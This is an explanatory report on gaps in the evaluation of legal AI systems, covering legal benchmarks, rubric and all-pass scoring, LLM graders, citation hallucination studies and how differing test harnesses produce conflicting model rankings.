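# Gaps in the evaluation of legal AI: metrics, jurisdictions and simulated proceedings

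## What is being tested when a legal AI system is evaluated, and what is said to be missing?

Evaluating legal AI means measuring how well computer systems do legal work, such as answering a question about a statute or drafting a contract. Most current systems run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Some are agents, in which the LLM works through a task in several steps and uses tools such as a search engine. Researchers usually test these systems, including agents, with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results.

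*Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts users of legal LLMs into judges, lawyers and the general public. Courts use LLMs to triage new cases, draft documents and check verdicts for consistency. Lawyers use them for research, contract review and the analysis of evidence. Members of the public ask what a statute means or how a procedure works, and they are the least able to notice a wrong answer. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) groups the uses of agents by area of practice: legal research, litigation, compliance, advice and transactions, and office administration. Litigation here includes mock trials in which LLMs play the judge and the lawyers.

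### One eviction question, from prompt to score

In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) drew 6,853 questions on housing law from a database of eviction laws. Legally trained researchers and students had looked up the answers for the database, jurisdiction by jurisdiction. One question is whether Alabama law specifies rebuttals (in effect, defences) for tenants who face eviction proceedings. The prompt gives the state and the question, and in some versions of the test it also includes passages of statute. One relevant passage provides that a landlord who accepts rent while knowing of a tenant's default generally loses the right to end the lease over that breach.

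The model answers "Yes" or "No", and its answer is scored against a reference answer, which here is "Yes". A matching answer counts as correct, and the final score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered 48.18% of questions correctly with no statute in the prompt, about the same as a coin toss. With passages a search system had found, it reached 71.71%. With passages human annotators had marked as relevant, it reached 77.98%, so it still got more than one question in five wrong even when given the relevant law. A single accuracy figure for a legal research tool therefore combines two abilities, finding the law and applying it.

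A correct "Yes" would not help the Alabama tenant much, because it does not identify the defence that fits the tenant's case, and the model may have guessed. The benchmark uses yes/no questions because free-form answers are hard to grade automatically. Where a question in the original database had several possible answers, Zheng and colleagues turned each answer into a separate question, such as whether eviction law explicitly regulates the landlords of floating homes. The statutes mostly date from 2021, so the benchmark also cannot test whether a system keeps up with changes in the law.

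Hu and colleagues point out that a model can reach a legally correct result through invalid reasoning. They add that a model may be unfit for use even when result and reasoning both look right, for instance because it treats people differently by sex or place of origin. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Law* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023, since updated to cover work up to July 2026) treats accuracy on a task, the relevance of retrieved documents, the faithfulness of citations and usefulness to professionals as separate properties, so a good score on one is not evidence of the others.

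### Which law, and which part of it

The Alabama item names a state because US eviction law varies from state to state. A jurisdiction is a territory or court system with its own law, and a correct answer in one may be wrong in another. Real users often don't name their jurisdiction. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that a chatbot must then infer it, that the language of the question influences the inference, and that the inference can be wrong even when the answer is otherwise fluent and plausible. Most earlier studies start from a known setting, so they would miss this failure.

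Jurisdictions also belong to different legal traditions. In common-law systems, such as those of England and most of the United States, higher courts' decisions bind lower courts, and much legal work consists of finding precedents and arguing over how similar they are to the current case. Civil-law systems, such as those of Germany and Taiwan, rest mainly on codes enacted by a legislature, and past judgments usually carry less formal weight. A test of whether a model can recall and apply articles of a code is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles precedent.

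Within any one legal system, substantive law sets out people's rights and duties, while procedural law governs how a dispute must be conducted. The eviction questions cover both. Whether a landlord can evict a tenant for failing to dispose of waste is a matter of substance, while whether the landlord may send the court papers by certified mail after the primary method of delivery has failed is a matter of procedure. A yes/no quiz can test whether an AI system knows a procedural rule, but not whether it can follow that rule through a hearing with several participants.

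### From classifying texts to acting out cases

Early benchmarks mostly tested text classification. *LexGLUE* (2021, formally published in 2022) combined seven English datasets drawn from US and European legal material. Six are classification tasks and the seventh is multiple choice, according to *Computational Law*, a review of legal datasets (Küçük and Can, 2025). One of the seven covers unfair terms of service. *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon* (2023) tested ChatGPT on it with a prompt containing a sentence from a website's terms, followed by a question and the list of permitted labels.

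Older language models needed many labelled examples to learn each such task, and these are expensive when lawyers do the labelling. LLMs can attempt a task from a prompt with a handful of examples. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023), in *LegalBench*, explain that this let researchers put their effort into writing more varied tasks. They assembled 162 tasks, many written by legal professionals, from 36 sources and grouped them by six types of reasoning.

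Four of the types follow a scheme familiar to American lawyers: spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it, conclude. Guha and colleagues illustrate it with a company that sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. The issue is where the company has its principal place of business. The rule, from a Supreme Court decision, is that this is the place from which senior officers direct the company. Those officers work in California, so the answer is California. The remaining two types are interpreting legal texts and understanding legal rhetoric. Guha and colleagues acknowledge a skew towards American law.

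*LawBench* (2023) did comparable work for China, with 20 tasks at three levels: memorising, understanding and applying legal knowledge. It tested 51 models and concluded that usable and reliable legal LLMs were still a long way off.

*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) notes that models have since saturated older tests of legal language understanding, so scores there have little room to rise. Some questions of the older kind are still hard, however. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) selected 78 hard examples from the eviction questions. The best of the models they tried, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored about 47 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" cases. Because the questions were chosen for difficulty and stronger models have appeared since, this score does not estimate general ability, but it does show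 how an average over thousands of questions can hide a cluster of failures.

Agent benchmarks came next, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) presented *LegalAgentBench* as the first for LLM agents in legal settings. Its 300 tasks are based on Chinese material. The agent works with 14 tables of data (on courts, companies and law firms, for example) and three searchable sets of documents, and it has 37 tools for searching, looking things up and doing arithmetic.

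In one task, the agent must find which courts are in the same area as the Beijing First Intermediate People's Court. It has to look up that court, learn that it is in Shijingshan District, and then request the list of courts there. The correct answer contains two court names. The success rate is the share of those final keywords that appear in the agent's answer, while the process rate also counts the intermediate keyword, the district. An agent that reported the district but only one of the two courts would score one half on success and two thirds on process. Counting the intermediate keyword was a real advance on scoring only the end result, but the method is still keyword matching, so a correct name inside a false sentence would earn credit. The sample task is also a database search that involves hardly any legal reasoning.

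Li and colleagues tested eight models, each with three ways of organising the work. The best overall result was 79.08%, from GPT-4o with the ReAct method, in which the model alternates between reasoning, using a tool and reading the result. The best score fell from 93% on tasks that needed one step to 61% on those that needed five. They note that the tasks mainly cover statutory law, and that performance in legal systems based on case law has yet to be explored.

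From 2025 the tests became interactive. In *Ready Jurist One*, Jia, Yue and colleagues (2025) placed models in simulated consultations and trials and scored both procedure and outcome. *LegalWorld* (2026) covers a lawsuit from start to finish. The research digest *Paper Trail* (2026) describes a different kind of test, the Legal Agent Benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. The agent receives an instruction and a client's file and must hand in a finished piece of work, which is marked against a rubric of separate criteria written by experts.

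### The five gaps

Liu and colleagues surveyed the field in between these developments, after the first interactive tests and before those of 2026. They list five problems with how researchers evaluate legal LLMs and agents:

1. Evaluations largely lack measures specific to law, such as compliance with procedure, and bias or fairness. Only a few studies address these. The survey cites Jia and colleagues for procedure and Xue and colleagues, who built the JudiFair benchmark, for fairness.
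2. Most datasets and evaluations come from the Chinese legal system, and relatively few from the United States, Europe or elsewhere. Since rules and procedures differ between jurisdictions, findings from one may not hold in another.
3. Many agent tests rely on LLMs that play lawyers or judges, and researchers have not sufficiently validated these simulations. It is unclear how far the behaviour resembles real practice, how much it changes with the wording of the prompt, and how far its flaws distort the results. The examples are the environments of Jia and colleagues and AgentCourt, a mock court with opposing lawyer agents.
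4. Multi-agent systems, in which several agents with separate roles exchange messages to finish one task, lack dedicated evaluation frameworks. Researchers rarely assess coordination, the coherence of the workflow or consistency between agents in a principled way. The survey points to three such systems, among them ChatLaw, a legal consultation system.
5. No widely accepted standard exists for fair comparison. Prompts and agent software that suit one model may hold another back, and many evaluations do not allow for this. Some studies vary the prompts, and *LegalAgentBench* varied the method of work, but each made its own choices.

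All five are observations from reading the literature, not measurements. The list describes "most" datasets and things "rarely" assessed without giving counts. Sun and colleagues, by comparison, document a search that screened 381 records and kept 327 technical studies, and even they do not treat their sample as a census.

The fifth point is the easiest to confirm, because the results of Li and colleagues already support it. When the models had to write a complete plan before carrying it out, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60.51% and GPT-4o scored 47.60%. With ReAct, Claude scored 65.79% and GPT-4o scored 79.08%. Testing with only one method would have shown a clear winner and missed that the other method reverses the ranking.

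The second point is more doubtful as stated. At least seven of the 14 benchmarks in the survey's summary table use Chinese legal material, which fits the claim. But *TW-LegalBench* (2026), published five months later, states that most legal benchmarks draw on common-law and English-speaking jurisdictions, and that civil-law jurisdictions like Taiwan lack them. The two statements cannot both be true of the field as a whole, though each is probably a fair description of the literature it considered. Küçük and Can had also described Swiss, Korean, Indian and Arabic-language benchmarks in March 2025, so legal benchmarks already extended beyond China and the United States.

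Hu and colleagues, whose survey appeared in the same month, lend some support to the first point, since they too want evaluation to cover reasoning and fairness as well as results. Their criticisms of existing tests are narrower. They say that tests of trustworthiness leave out privacy risks and toxic output, and that tests of reasoning depend on hand-written rubrics that are hard to extend to large datasets.

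Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their survey leans towards English-language publications and systems, and that for commercial products they relied mainly on press releases, product documentation and vendors' websites. They had no access to internal evaluations and could not check vendors' claims. These limits matter more here than in most surveys because four of the five points assert that something is scarce or absent. If a company tested how well its agents coordinate but kept the results private, the survey would miss them.

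## What do legal benchmarks count as a good answer, and who decides?

A senior lawyer reviewing a memo checks that the conclusion is right, that it rests on law that is still in force and binds the court in question, and that each citation supports the claim it is attached to. The lawyer also expects the writer to acknowledge where the law is unsettled, and treats a missed deadline as a more serious error than a clumsy heading. How a benchmark scores answers determines how much of this assessment it captures.

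### Fixed answers and reference texts

Matching an answer with a stored label, as in the eviction test, costs almost nothing and suits questions with one short answer. Guha and colleagues rely largely on such labels in LegalBench, and the testing company Vals AI ranks 149 models on it. On 1 October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro stands at 84.32%, so new models have added about four points in a year and a half. Scores this close together hardly separate strong models, and they don't show whether the remaining errors come from hard law or doubtful labels.

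Accuracy also depends on how many wrong answers a question offers. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built the *LEXAM* benchmark from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. They kept the wording of 385 multiple-choice questions and varied only the number of options. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.61% with four options and 35.62% with thirty-two. Some of the drop occurs because random guessing yields 25% with four options and about 3% with thirty-two.

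A correct label shows that the model reached the right result, but not the authority or date of the law behind it. All errors count the same, whether they concern a filing deadline or a point of style. A model that has to pick a label also cannot indicate that courts are divided.

Older measures for longer answers, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. An answer can therefore score well by using the right vocabulary, even if it gets the law wrong. For example, "the tenant may withhold rent" and "the tenant may not withhold rent" differ by one word but state opposite rules. Two sound answers may also share few phrases. For these reasons, Fan and colleagues rejected such measures for their 2,841 open questions and instead had language models mark the answers against professors' reference solutions.

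### Rubrics and the cost of one omission

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, updated in August 2026, marks answers against rubrics, as Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark does. Practising lawyers wrote the rubrics, which average about nine items each. Agents research a question of US law with search tools and submit a written answer. In one sample question, a Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers, both break down, and the manufacturer behind the warranty goes bankrupt. The agent must decide whether the company may stop paying the finance firm that bought the trailers. A yes/no test could check only that the answer is "no", while a rubric can also require the answer to identify the contract as a finance lease and cite the Virginia statute that makes the payments unconditional.

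Claude Opus 5 earned 90.58% of the available points on this benchmark's 208 test questions, but only 55.29% of its answers met every item in their rubric. In the other 93 answers, something the lawyers considered essential was missing or wrong. A user who saw only the partial-credit score or the model's 86.97% on LegalBench would not expect so many incomplete answers.

Much of the gap arises because completing a rubric requires meeting every item. A model with a 90.58% chance of meeting each item, independently of the others, would complete a ten-item rubric only about 37% of the time. The actual rate is higher, partly because some rubrics are short and probably also because missed items are concentrated in the same answers.

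Vals AI treats the all-pass figure as primary because a partly correct answer can seem sound while omitting a critical point. That makes sense for someone who will rely on the answer as it stands. A lawyer who uses the answer as a first draft may learn more from the partial-credit score, which also gives more weight to important items. All-pass scoring ignores how serious an error is, so an answer that omits one condition fails just like an answer that states the opposite of the law.

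Rubrics of this kind list what an answer must contain, so they may also fail to penalize false statements in any additional material. The models write far more than the lawyers did. The lawyers' reference answers average 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averages about 2,300.

The benchmark does test two qualities that simple labels leave out: whether an answer reconciles several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions, and whether it recognizes that a rule is still good law or how it changed over time. The evaluated models had more trouble with the first. Their answers passed 20.7% of the time on questions that required reconciling authorities, compared with 27.3% on questions about whether a rule was current or how it had changed, and 28.4% overall.

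### Invented sources and unsupported claims

A model may invent a source, or it may cite a real source that does not support the claim. A database search exposes most invented sources, but somebody has to read a real source to check whether it supports the claim.

Early studies reported invented citations together with other errors. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) found that the legal research tools of the time "hallucinated", meaning they gave false or made-up information, on at least one query in six. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tracked invented citations separately. They gave 92 drafting prompts to eight successive default models of ChatGPT and looked up over 8,000 case citations. About 25% were false for the GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of 2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. They counted a citation as false only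 if the case did not exist or the name and reference belonged to different cases, so the true error rates are higher.

Even this simple check depends on how complete the database is, because a real case that is missing from it looks the same as an invented one. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked identical texts from four systems against two snapshots, made ten weeks apart, of one national registry of court decisions. It found hallucination rates of 15–21% with the earlier snapshot and 0.1–1.1% with the later one, and the ranking of the systems changed.

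*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tests whether models notice unsupported claims by corrupting real citations from US court opinions and briefs. Some of the corrupted citations pointed to an unrelated case, and others to the wrong page of the right case. The models saw the passage and the cited text, and had to decide whether the cited text supported the claim. Fourteen model configurations caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37–61% of the wrong-page citations from court opinions and 52–83% of those from briefs. They tended to accept a wrong page because it discussed the right topic.

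Catching more errors usually meant more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the wrong pages but also rejected 34.9% of the sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the wrong pages and rejected 4.1% of the sound citations. A neighbouring page can sometimes support the claim as well, so a few of the pages labelled wrong may be acceptable. Legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84–88% of the time.

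Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found the same weakness when they planted five kinds of citation error in excerpts from real briefs. A GPT-5 agent with access to legal databases caught 84.4% of all errors but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because public access to page numbers is poor. Its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms (F1) was 55.0%, which implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were right.

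A source can support a sentence and still be the wrong authority for the case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, proposes checking each claim against the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the proceedings and the status of the source. A dissenting opinion, for instance, cannot support the same claim as a statute in force. In one of the paper's examples, an answer gives 30 days as the time limit for an appeal and cites a real federal rule. The rule does contain that limit, but the answer is too broad because some appeals have other limits, including those in civil cases in which the US government is a party.

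*LegalCiteBench* (2026) adds a duty to admit uncertainty. It counts how often a model names a specific but unreliable authority, which the model can avoid by saying that it does not know. For its main recovery tasks, it compares the model's citations with those in the original court opinion. This makes the score easy to audit, but a model gets no credit for an equally good precedent that the court did not cite.

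### What lawyers prefer

Some qualities are hard to write into a rubric. Julian Nyarko, who teaches contracts at Stanford, says in the law school's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* that even academics do not agree on what a good contract is. Instead of using a rubric, evaluators can show experts two outputs and ask which is better.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared pairwise choice with rubric scoring. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce excellent, good and intermediate work on 30 tasks from Harvey. Fifty-one lawyers then judged the work, using rubrics for some tasks and choosing between pairs for others. When choosing, they preferred the output intended to be better 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores put that output ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, barely above chance. Choosing was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against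 4.7 for rubrics.

However, the better outputs were usually longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed which output was longer in 300 further comparisons, they estimated that about 66% of the preference method's advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of that association may be legitimate, since thorough work takes more words. The intended ranking also came from the prompts, and nobody checked it against the law. The experiment is therefore better evidence that lawyers recognise thoroughness than that they catch legal errors.

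In the best-known preference study, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen contracts professors from 14 US law schools wrote questions of the kind students ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor answered ten questions written by others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool with access to the course textbook, answered all 40. In 2,918 blind comparisons, some of them between the two AI systems, the professors picked the answer they would rather give a student. They preferred the AI answer in about 75% of the comparisons between AI and human answers. They flagged 3.53% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers.

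The professors were asked to write for no more than about three minutes and do no research, so their answers were not their best work. The AI systems had a target length based on the professors' sample answers, yet longer answers still won more often. Length and other surface features explained only part of the AI's lead, and Nyarko's impression is that the AI answers covered more exceptions and edge cases. Only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part, and those from top-ranked schools were over-represented.

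None of the professors graded the answers for correctness. Some questions asked only what a case or code provision says, so they could have been graded against an answer key. Gemini won 77.17% of its contests on those questions, but an answer can win a contest even when both answers are wrong. Contracts teachers would probably notice a plainly false rule, so this result and the low rate of harm flags are fair evidence that the AI made few glaring mistakes. They are much weaker evidence about errors that teachers would catch only by looking up the source, such as citing a real case for something it did not decide.

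Lawyers' ratings of correctness can depend on who they believe wrote the document. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students gave higher marks for correctness to documents labelled as human work. The Stanford study avoided this problem by hiding who had written each answer.

### Language models as graders

Lawyers' time is expensive, so most benchmarks with open answers now use a language model to grade the outputs. The survey by Liu and colleagues discusses these graders' fidelity, meaning how closely their marks follow the way legal experts assess quality. It describes several attempts to improve fidelity, such as splitting a long answer into small legal points or giving the grader relevant documents.

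Fan and colleagues put unusual effort into their grading method. Two legally trained members of the team repeatedly revised the grading prompt, paying particular attention to penalties for errors such as invented statutes. Three models then mark each answer, and the answer receives the lowest of the three marks, which limits the effect of any leniency a model shows towards models from its own family.

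To test the grader, three Swiss-trained legal experts independently rated 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.70 and differed by 1.95 points on average. Their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49. Fan and colleagues also left out each expert in turn and checked whether the grader's rating or that expert's was closer to the average of the other two. The grader's was closer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. By this test the grader can replace an expert, although the test favours a grader whose ratings stay near the middle. The grader's ratings differed most from the experts' on answers where the experts disagreed with each other.

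Results elsewhere are less uniform. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini's marks correlated at 0.76 with the average of blind human reviewers. Its marks differed from that average by 10.8 points, while the reviewers' marks for a single solution spanned 23.9 points. But compared with the expert who had created the task, the grader passed a replacement test on solutions written by people and failed it on solutions written by LLMs, the kind a benchmark has to grade. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared its grader with four legal experts on 50 appeal cases. The correlation was 0.77 for consistency with the verdict but 0.45 for consistency with the facts.

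Graders can also err mostly in one direction. On questions about statutes, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found 88.3% agreement between its grader and human raters. The grader rejected an answer that the humans accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that they rejected in only 0.9%. A strict grader lowers every score, and it lowers the scores of brief answers most if it treats missing detail as an error.

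For Legal Research Bench, Vals AI reports that its GPT-5.4 grader agrees with the majority of three human experts 87.4% of the time, compared with 83.4% for a single expert. If those figures refer to individual rubric items, all-pass scoring magnifies grading errors, because one wrongly marked item is enough to fail a complete answer.

Agreement between LLM graders is a poor substitute for agreement with lawyers. The four graders in *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests work at the level of a magistrate, ranked the models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1, but a shared bias could produce the same figure. Yang and colleagues did compare GPT-5.4's rankings with those of lawyers, and found an average correlation of 0.375 when both made pairwise comparisons and 0.200 when both used rubrics.

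Kappa values from different studies need to be compared with care, because kappa can be very low despite high agreement when nearly all items receive the same rating. In Verma's check of citations from briefs, all three analysts agreed on 80% of the shared items, yet a standard kappa was −0.07.

### When competent lawyers disagree

All of these comparisons use lawyers' judgments as the standard, but even the same lawyer's judgments are not consistent. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* describes a study in which an AI regraded law exams. The AI's marks sometimes agreed with a professor's first marks almost as well as the professor's second marks did.

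Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, found the source of one such disagreement. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council marked the same 15 essays using the same official grading rules and reference answers, which they had written themselves. They largely agreed on ten of the essays. The other five answered a question about a company director's authority. Some candidates reached the right result from a general rule without naming the section that contains the decisive exception. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

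Both readings are defensible. The reference answer names the missing section, but the grading rules do not specify how many points to deduct for omitting it. Twenty-six LLM graders then scored the same essays. Twenty-two scored the disputed answers in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the stricter reading. The study is small, but any benchmark that picks the grader closest to the average lawyer will tend to lose the minority view.

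Benchmarks could accept more than one answer. Akarajaradwong and colleagues published all the examiners' marks, so a later benchmark could credit either reading. This works for disagreements that somebody has already noticed, but a sound argument that no examiner anticipated would still fail.

Benchmarks can also separate settled questions from open ones. Salinas and colleagues let the professors label their questions, for example as having a clear answer, involving a vague standard or lacking a clear precedent. A single reference answer is reasonable for a question with a clear answer. For the rest, a benchmark could give credit to responses that say the law is unsettled.

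A third approach scores the argument. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) breaks a case into its legal issues and checks whether the response covers each one and reaches the right conclusion on it. Seven Korean lawyers tested the rubrics on 300 issues. With this approach, a response can earn credit for sound steps even if its final result is wrong, but the rubric still needs a correct conclusion for each issue, so the same disagreement can arise over individual issues.

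Preference judgments need no reference answer. "Two opposing arguments can both be good," says Sarath Sanga, one of the professors behind the Stanford study, in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, so a benchmark that reports only the winner omits the views of a large minority.

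## Can scores be compared across models, test set-ups and organisations?

A published score depends on the harness as well as the grader's marks. The harness is the software around a model in a test: its tools, instructions, limits and grading code. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) shows how much the harness matters, because several organisations run models on it and publish conflicting rankings.

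### How LAB works

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 public tasks in 24 practice areas, with more than 75,000 criteria written by experts. The team started from real client matters, split them into jobs that a partner might give an associate, and used a document-generation system to produce scenarios in bulk. Instructions average 50 words, and the client's files mix relevant and irrelevant documents.

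In one task, a company wants to buy the fictional Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. The agent must search Crestview's papers for change-of-control clauses, which can give the other side of a contract new rights when the company is sold. It must then assess the risk to the deal and draft a memo for the board. Eight important contracts are mixed in with papers that may not matter, such as a deferred compensation plan. The rubric has 57 criteria on nine legal issues. An easy criterion is whether the memo reports that a licence stops being exclusive after the sale, and a harder one is whether it reconciles conflicting definitions of "change of control" across the contracts.

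Like Legal Research Bench, LAB uses all-pass scoring. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful.

Harvey also keeps a private set of tasks for scoring that model developers cannot access. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) reported the first scores on 26 May in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 7.1% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5.4%, GPT-5.5 passed 2.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 0.8%. A different model led in each of three groups of practice areas, and they concluded that no single model suits all legal work. The scores are too low to support that conclusion. If the private set already held 120 tasks, as it did by July, GPT-5.5 passed only two or three in total, so it led one group by passing at most three tasks.

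Scores have since risen. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a ranking of 44 models dated 19 November, puts Gemini 4 Argon first with a score of 27.08% on the 120 private tasks. The agents have six tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files and running commands. They have no internet access, so they cannot look up the law and must rely on the files and what the model learned in training. Two LLM graders, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each mark every criterion. Vals AI calculates the share of tasks that pass in full according to each grader, then averages the two shares.

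Each of the 120 tasks is worth 0.83 percentage points. If the tasks are a random sample of legal work, a score of 27% has a standard error of about four points. Muse Ember came second with 25.00%, two and a half tasks behind the leader, and a different set of tasks could easily reverse that order. The difference in running costs is much clearer, with Gemini 4 Argon costing $10.55 per task and Muse Ember $0.12.

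### How 96% becomes 27%

Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6%, a difference of less than two percentage points. Their task pass rates differed by eleven points, with GPT-6.2 Astra passing 16.25% of the tasks.

Most of this follows from the same multiplication as on Legal Research Bench, but LAB's rubrics are longer. Its public tasks average 60 criteria (75,000 divided by 1,250). If the private tasks have 60 criteria each, a model with an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion would pass only about 10% of those tasks.

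The observed 27% is well above that, and clustered failures are again a likely reason. In the Crestview task, each legal issue accounts for four to nine criteria, so an agent that overlooks one contract can fail several criteria at once.

Unequal rubrics could also have this effect. If half the tasks had 20 criteria and half had 100, the average would still be 60 criteria, but even without clustering the model would pass about 47% of the short tasks and 2% of the long ones, or 25% overall. Rubric lengths do vary widely. In Harvey's description of similar tasks, the largest have hundreds of criteria. The overall figures therefore cannot show how much of the gap is due to clustering.

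Many failed tasks missed only a few criteria. Gemini 4 Argon failed 3.7% of criteria, which at 60 criteria per task comes to about three for each task it failed. Whether a lawyer could fix such a document in minutes depends on which criteria it missed.

Grading errors multiply too. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of criteria at random, a flawless submission to a 60-criterion task has only a 55% chance of passing. Averaging the pass rates of two such graders leaves the expected result at 55%. If three graders voted on each criterion, two would have to make the same mistake to fail it wrongly. Flawless work would then pass about 98% of the time if their errors were independent, though real graders probably share some errors.

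A 1% error rate may be too low, given how often Vals AI's grader for Legal Research Bench disagreed with experts. Graders can also accept work they should reject, which raises scores. Only having lawyers re-mark a sample of LAB submissions could show which error is more common.

### What changed in version 1.1

The November ranking replaced an earlier one, and the list of changes shows that many failures can be unrelated to legal ability. Harvey removed 17 criteria that no submission could meet and replaced a source document that did not match its task. If the private tasks average 60 criteria, those 17 were only about 0.2% of the total. But if each belonged to a different task, 14% of the tasks were impossible to pass with accurate grading.

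Other changes affect what the graders can see. Some LAB tasks require a redline, a contract with insertions and deletions marked. Vals AI found that the grading software lost these marks when it read the files, so the graders could not see the edits they were supposed to assess. Vals AI fixed this, and Harvey's updated software now also shows the graders comments in Word files. Another fix ensures that the graders receive documents saved under certain folder names.

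Several changes help agents finish. When a long task exceeds the amount of text a model can handle at once, the harness now condenses the earlier material and continues, whereas before the run would fail. The agent also has an explicit command for declaring its work finished, and it gets a reminder if it stops without using it.

Finally, Vals AI changed how it calculates the share of criteria met. Previously, a criterion counted only if both graders accepted it. Version 1.1 averages the two graders' figures, which gives a higher number for identical work. Vals AI reran every model and warns against comparing the results with the old ranking. Since the tasks, the harness and one of the statistics changed together, a model's improvement between versions could come from any of them.

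### The same models on other rankings

Vals AI gives the same warning about the rankings of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that built its own version of the test. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, July 2026) lists the main differences. The firm used its own harness and shorter prompts, left out Harvey's tools for producing documents, and relied on one grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also required exact file names, while Harvey's software tolerates small errors, so a sound memo with a slightly wrong file name could fail the firm's version but pass Harvey's.

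Claude Fable 5 led that July ranking with 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models passed no task. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 5.00% on the Vals AI ranking in November. The two rankings used different harnesses, graders and editions of the tasks, so the lower score does not show that the model got worse.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, as it stood in early December 2026, is newer than the Vals AI ranking. It averages the verdicts of three graders and adds a check for hallucinations against the source documents. A submission that meets every criterion still scores zero if it contains a false statement that would mislead a reader about something substantive. Harvey's studies with lawyers had found that hallucinations strongly influence which outputs the lawyers prefer.

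The table compares seven models that appear on both rankings. For the second, it uses each model's best listed result.

| Model | Tasks passed, Vals AI | Tasks passed, Artificial Analysis | Criteria met, Artificial Analysis | Misleading false statements per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder | 23.75% | 10.0% | 95.1% | 0.89 |
| Wonder Full | 23.33% | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.25% | 9.4% | 91.2% | 0.36 |
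| Grok 4.7 | 18.33% | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.25% | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.08% | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.00% | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Meta's Wonder beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 7.5 points on one ranking and loses by five on the other. The hallucination check probably explains much of this, since Wonder averaged almost one misleading false statement per task and GPT-6.2 Astra about one in every 17 tasks. But the check cannot be the only cause of differences between the rankings, because it can only lower scores, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored slightly higher where it applied. Those two increases amount to two or three tasks each and may be due to chance, the harness or the graders.

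Even within one ranking, scores depend on a model's settings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0% at its highest reasoning effort and 8.1% at medium. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 leads with 20.8%, but it apparently has a built-in legal search index. If so, its score reflects that index as well as the underlying model.

Mercor, a company that runs benchmarks and helps build training data, publishes a third ranking, *Harvey LAB*. Its top score is 27.4%, almost the same as on the Vals AI ranking, but the two scores measure different things. Mercor uses LAB's public tasks, which now number 1,749 and include contract work for in-house legal teams. Harvey encourages developers to train models on these public tasks, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with them.

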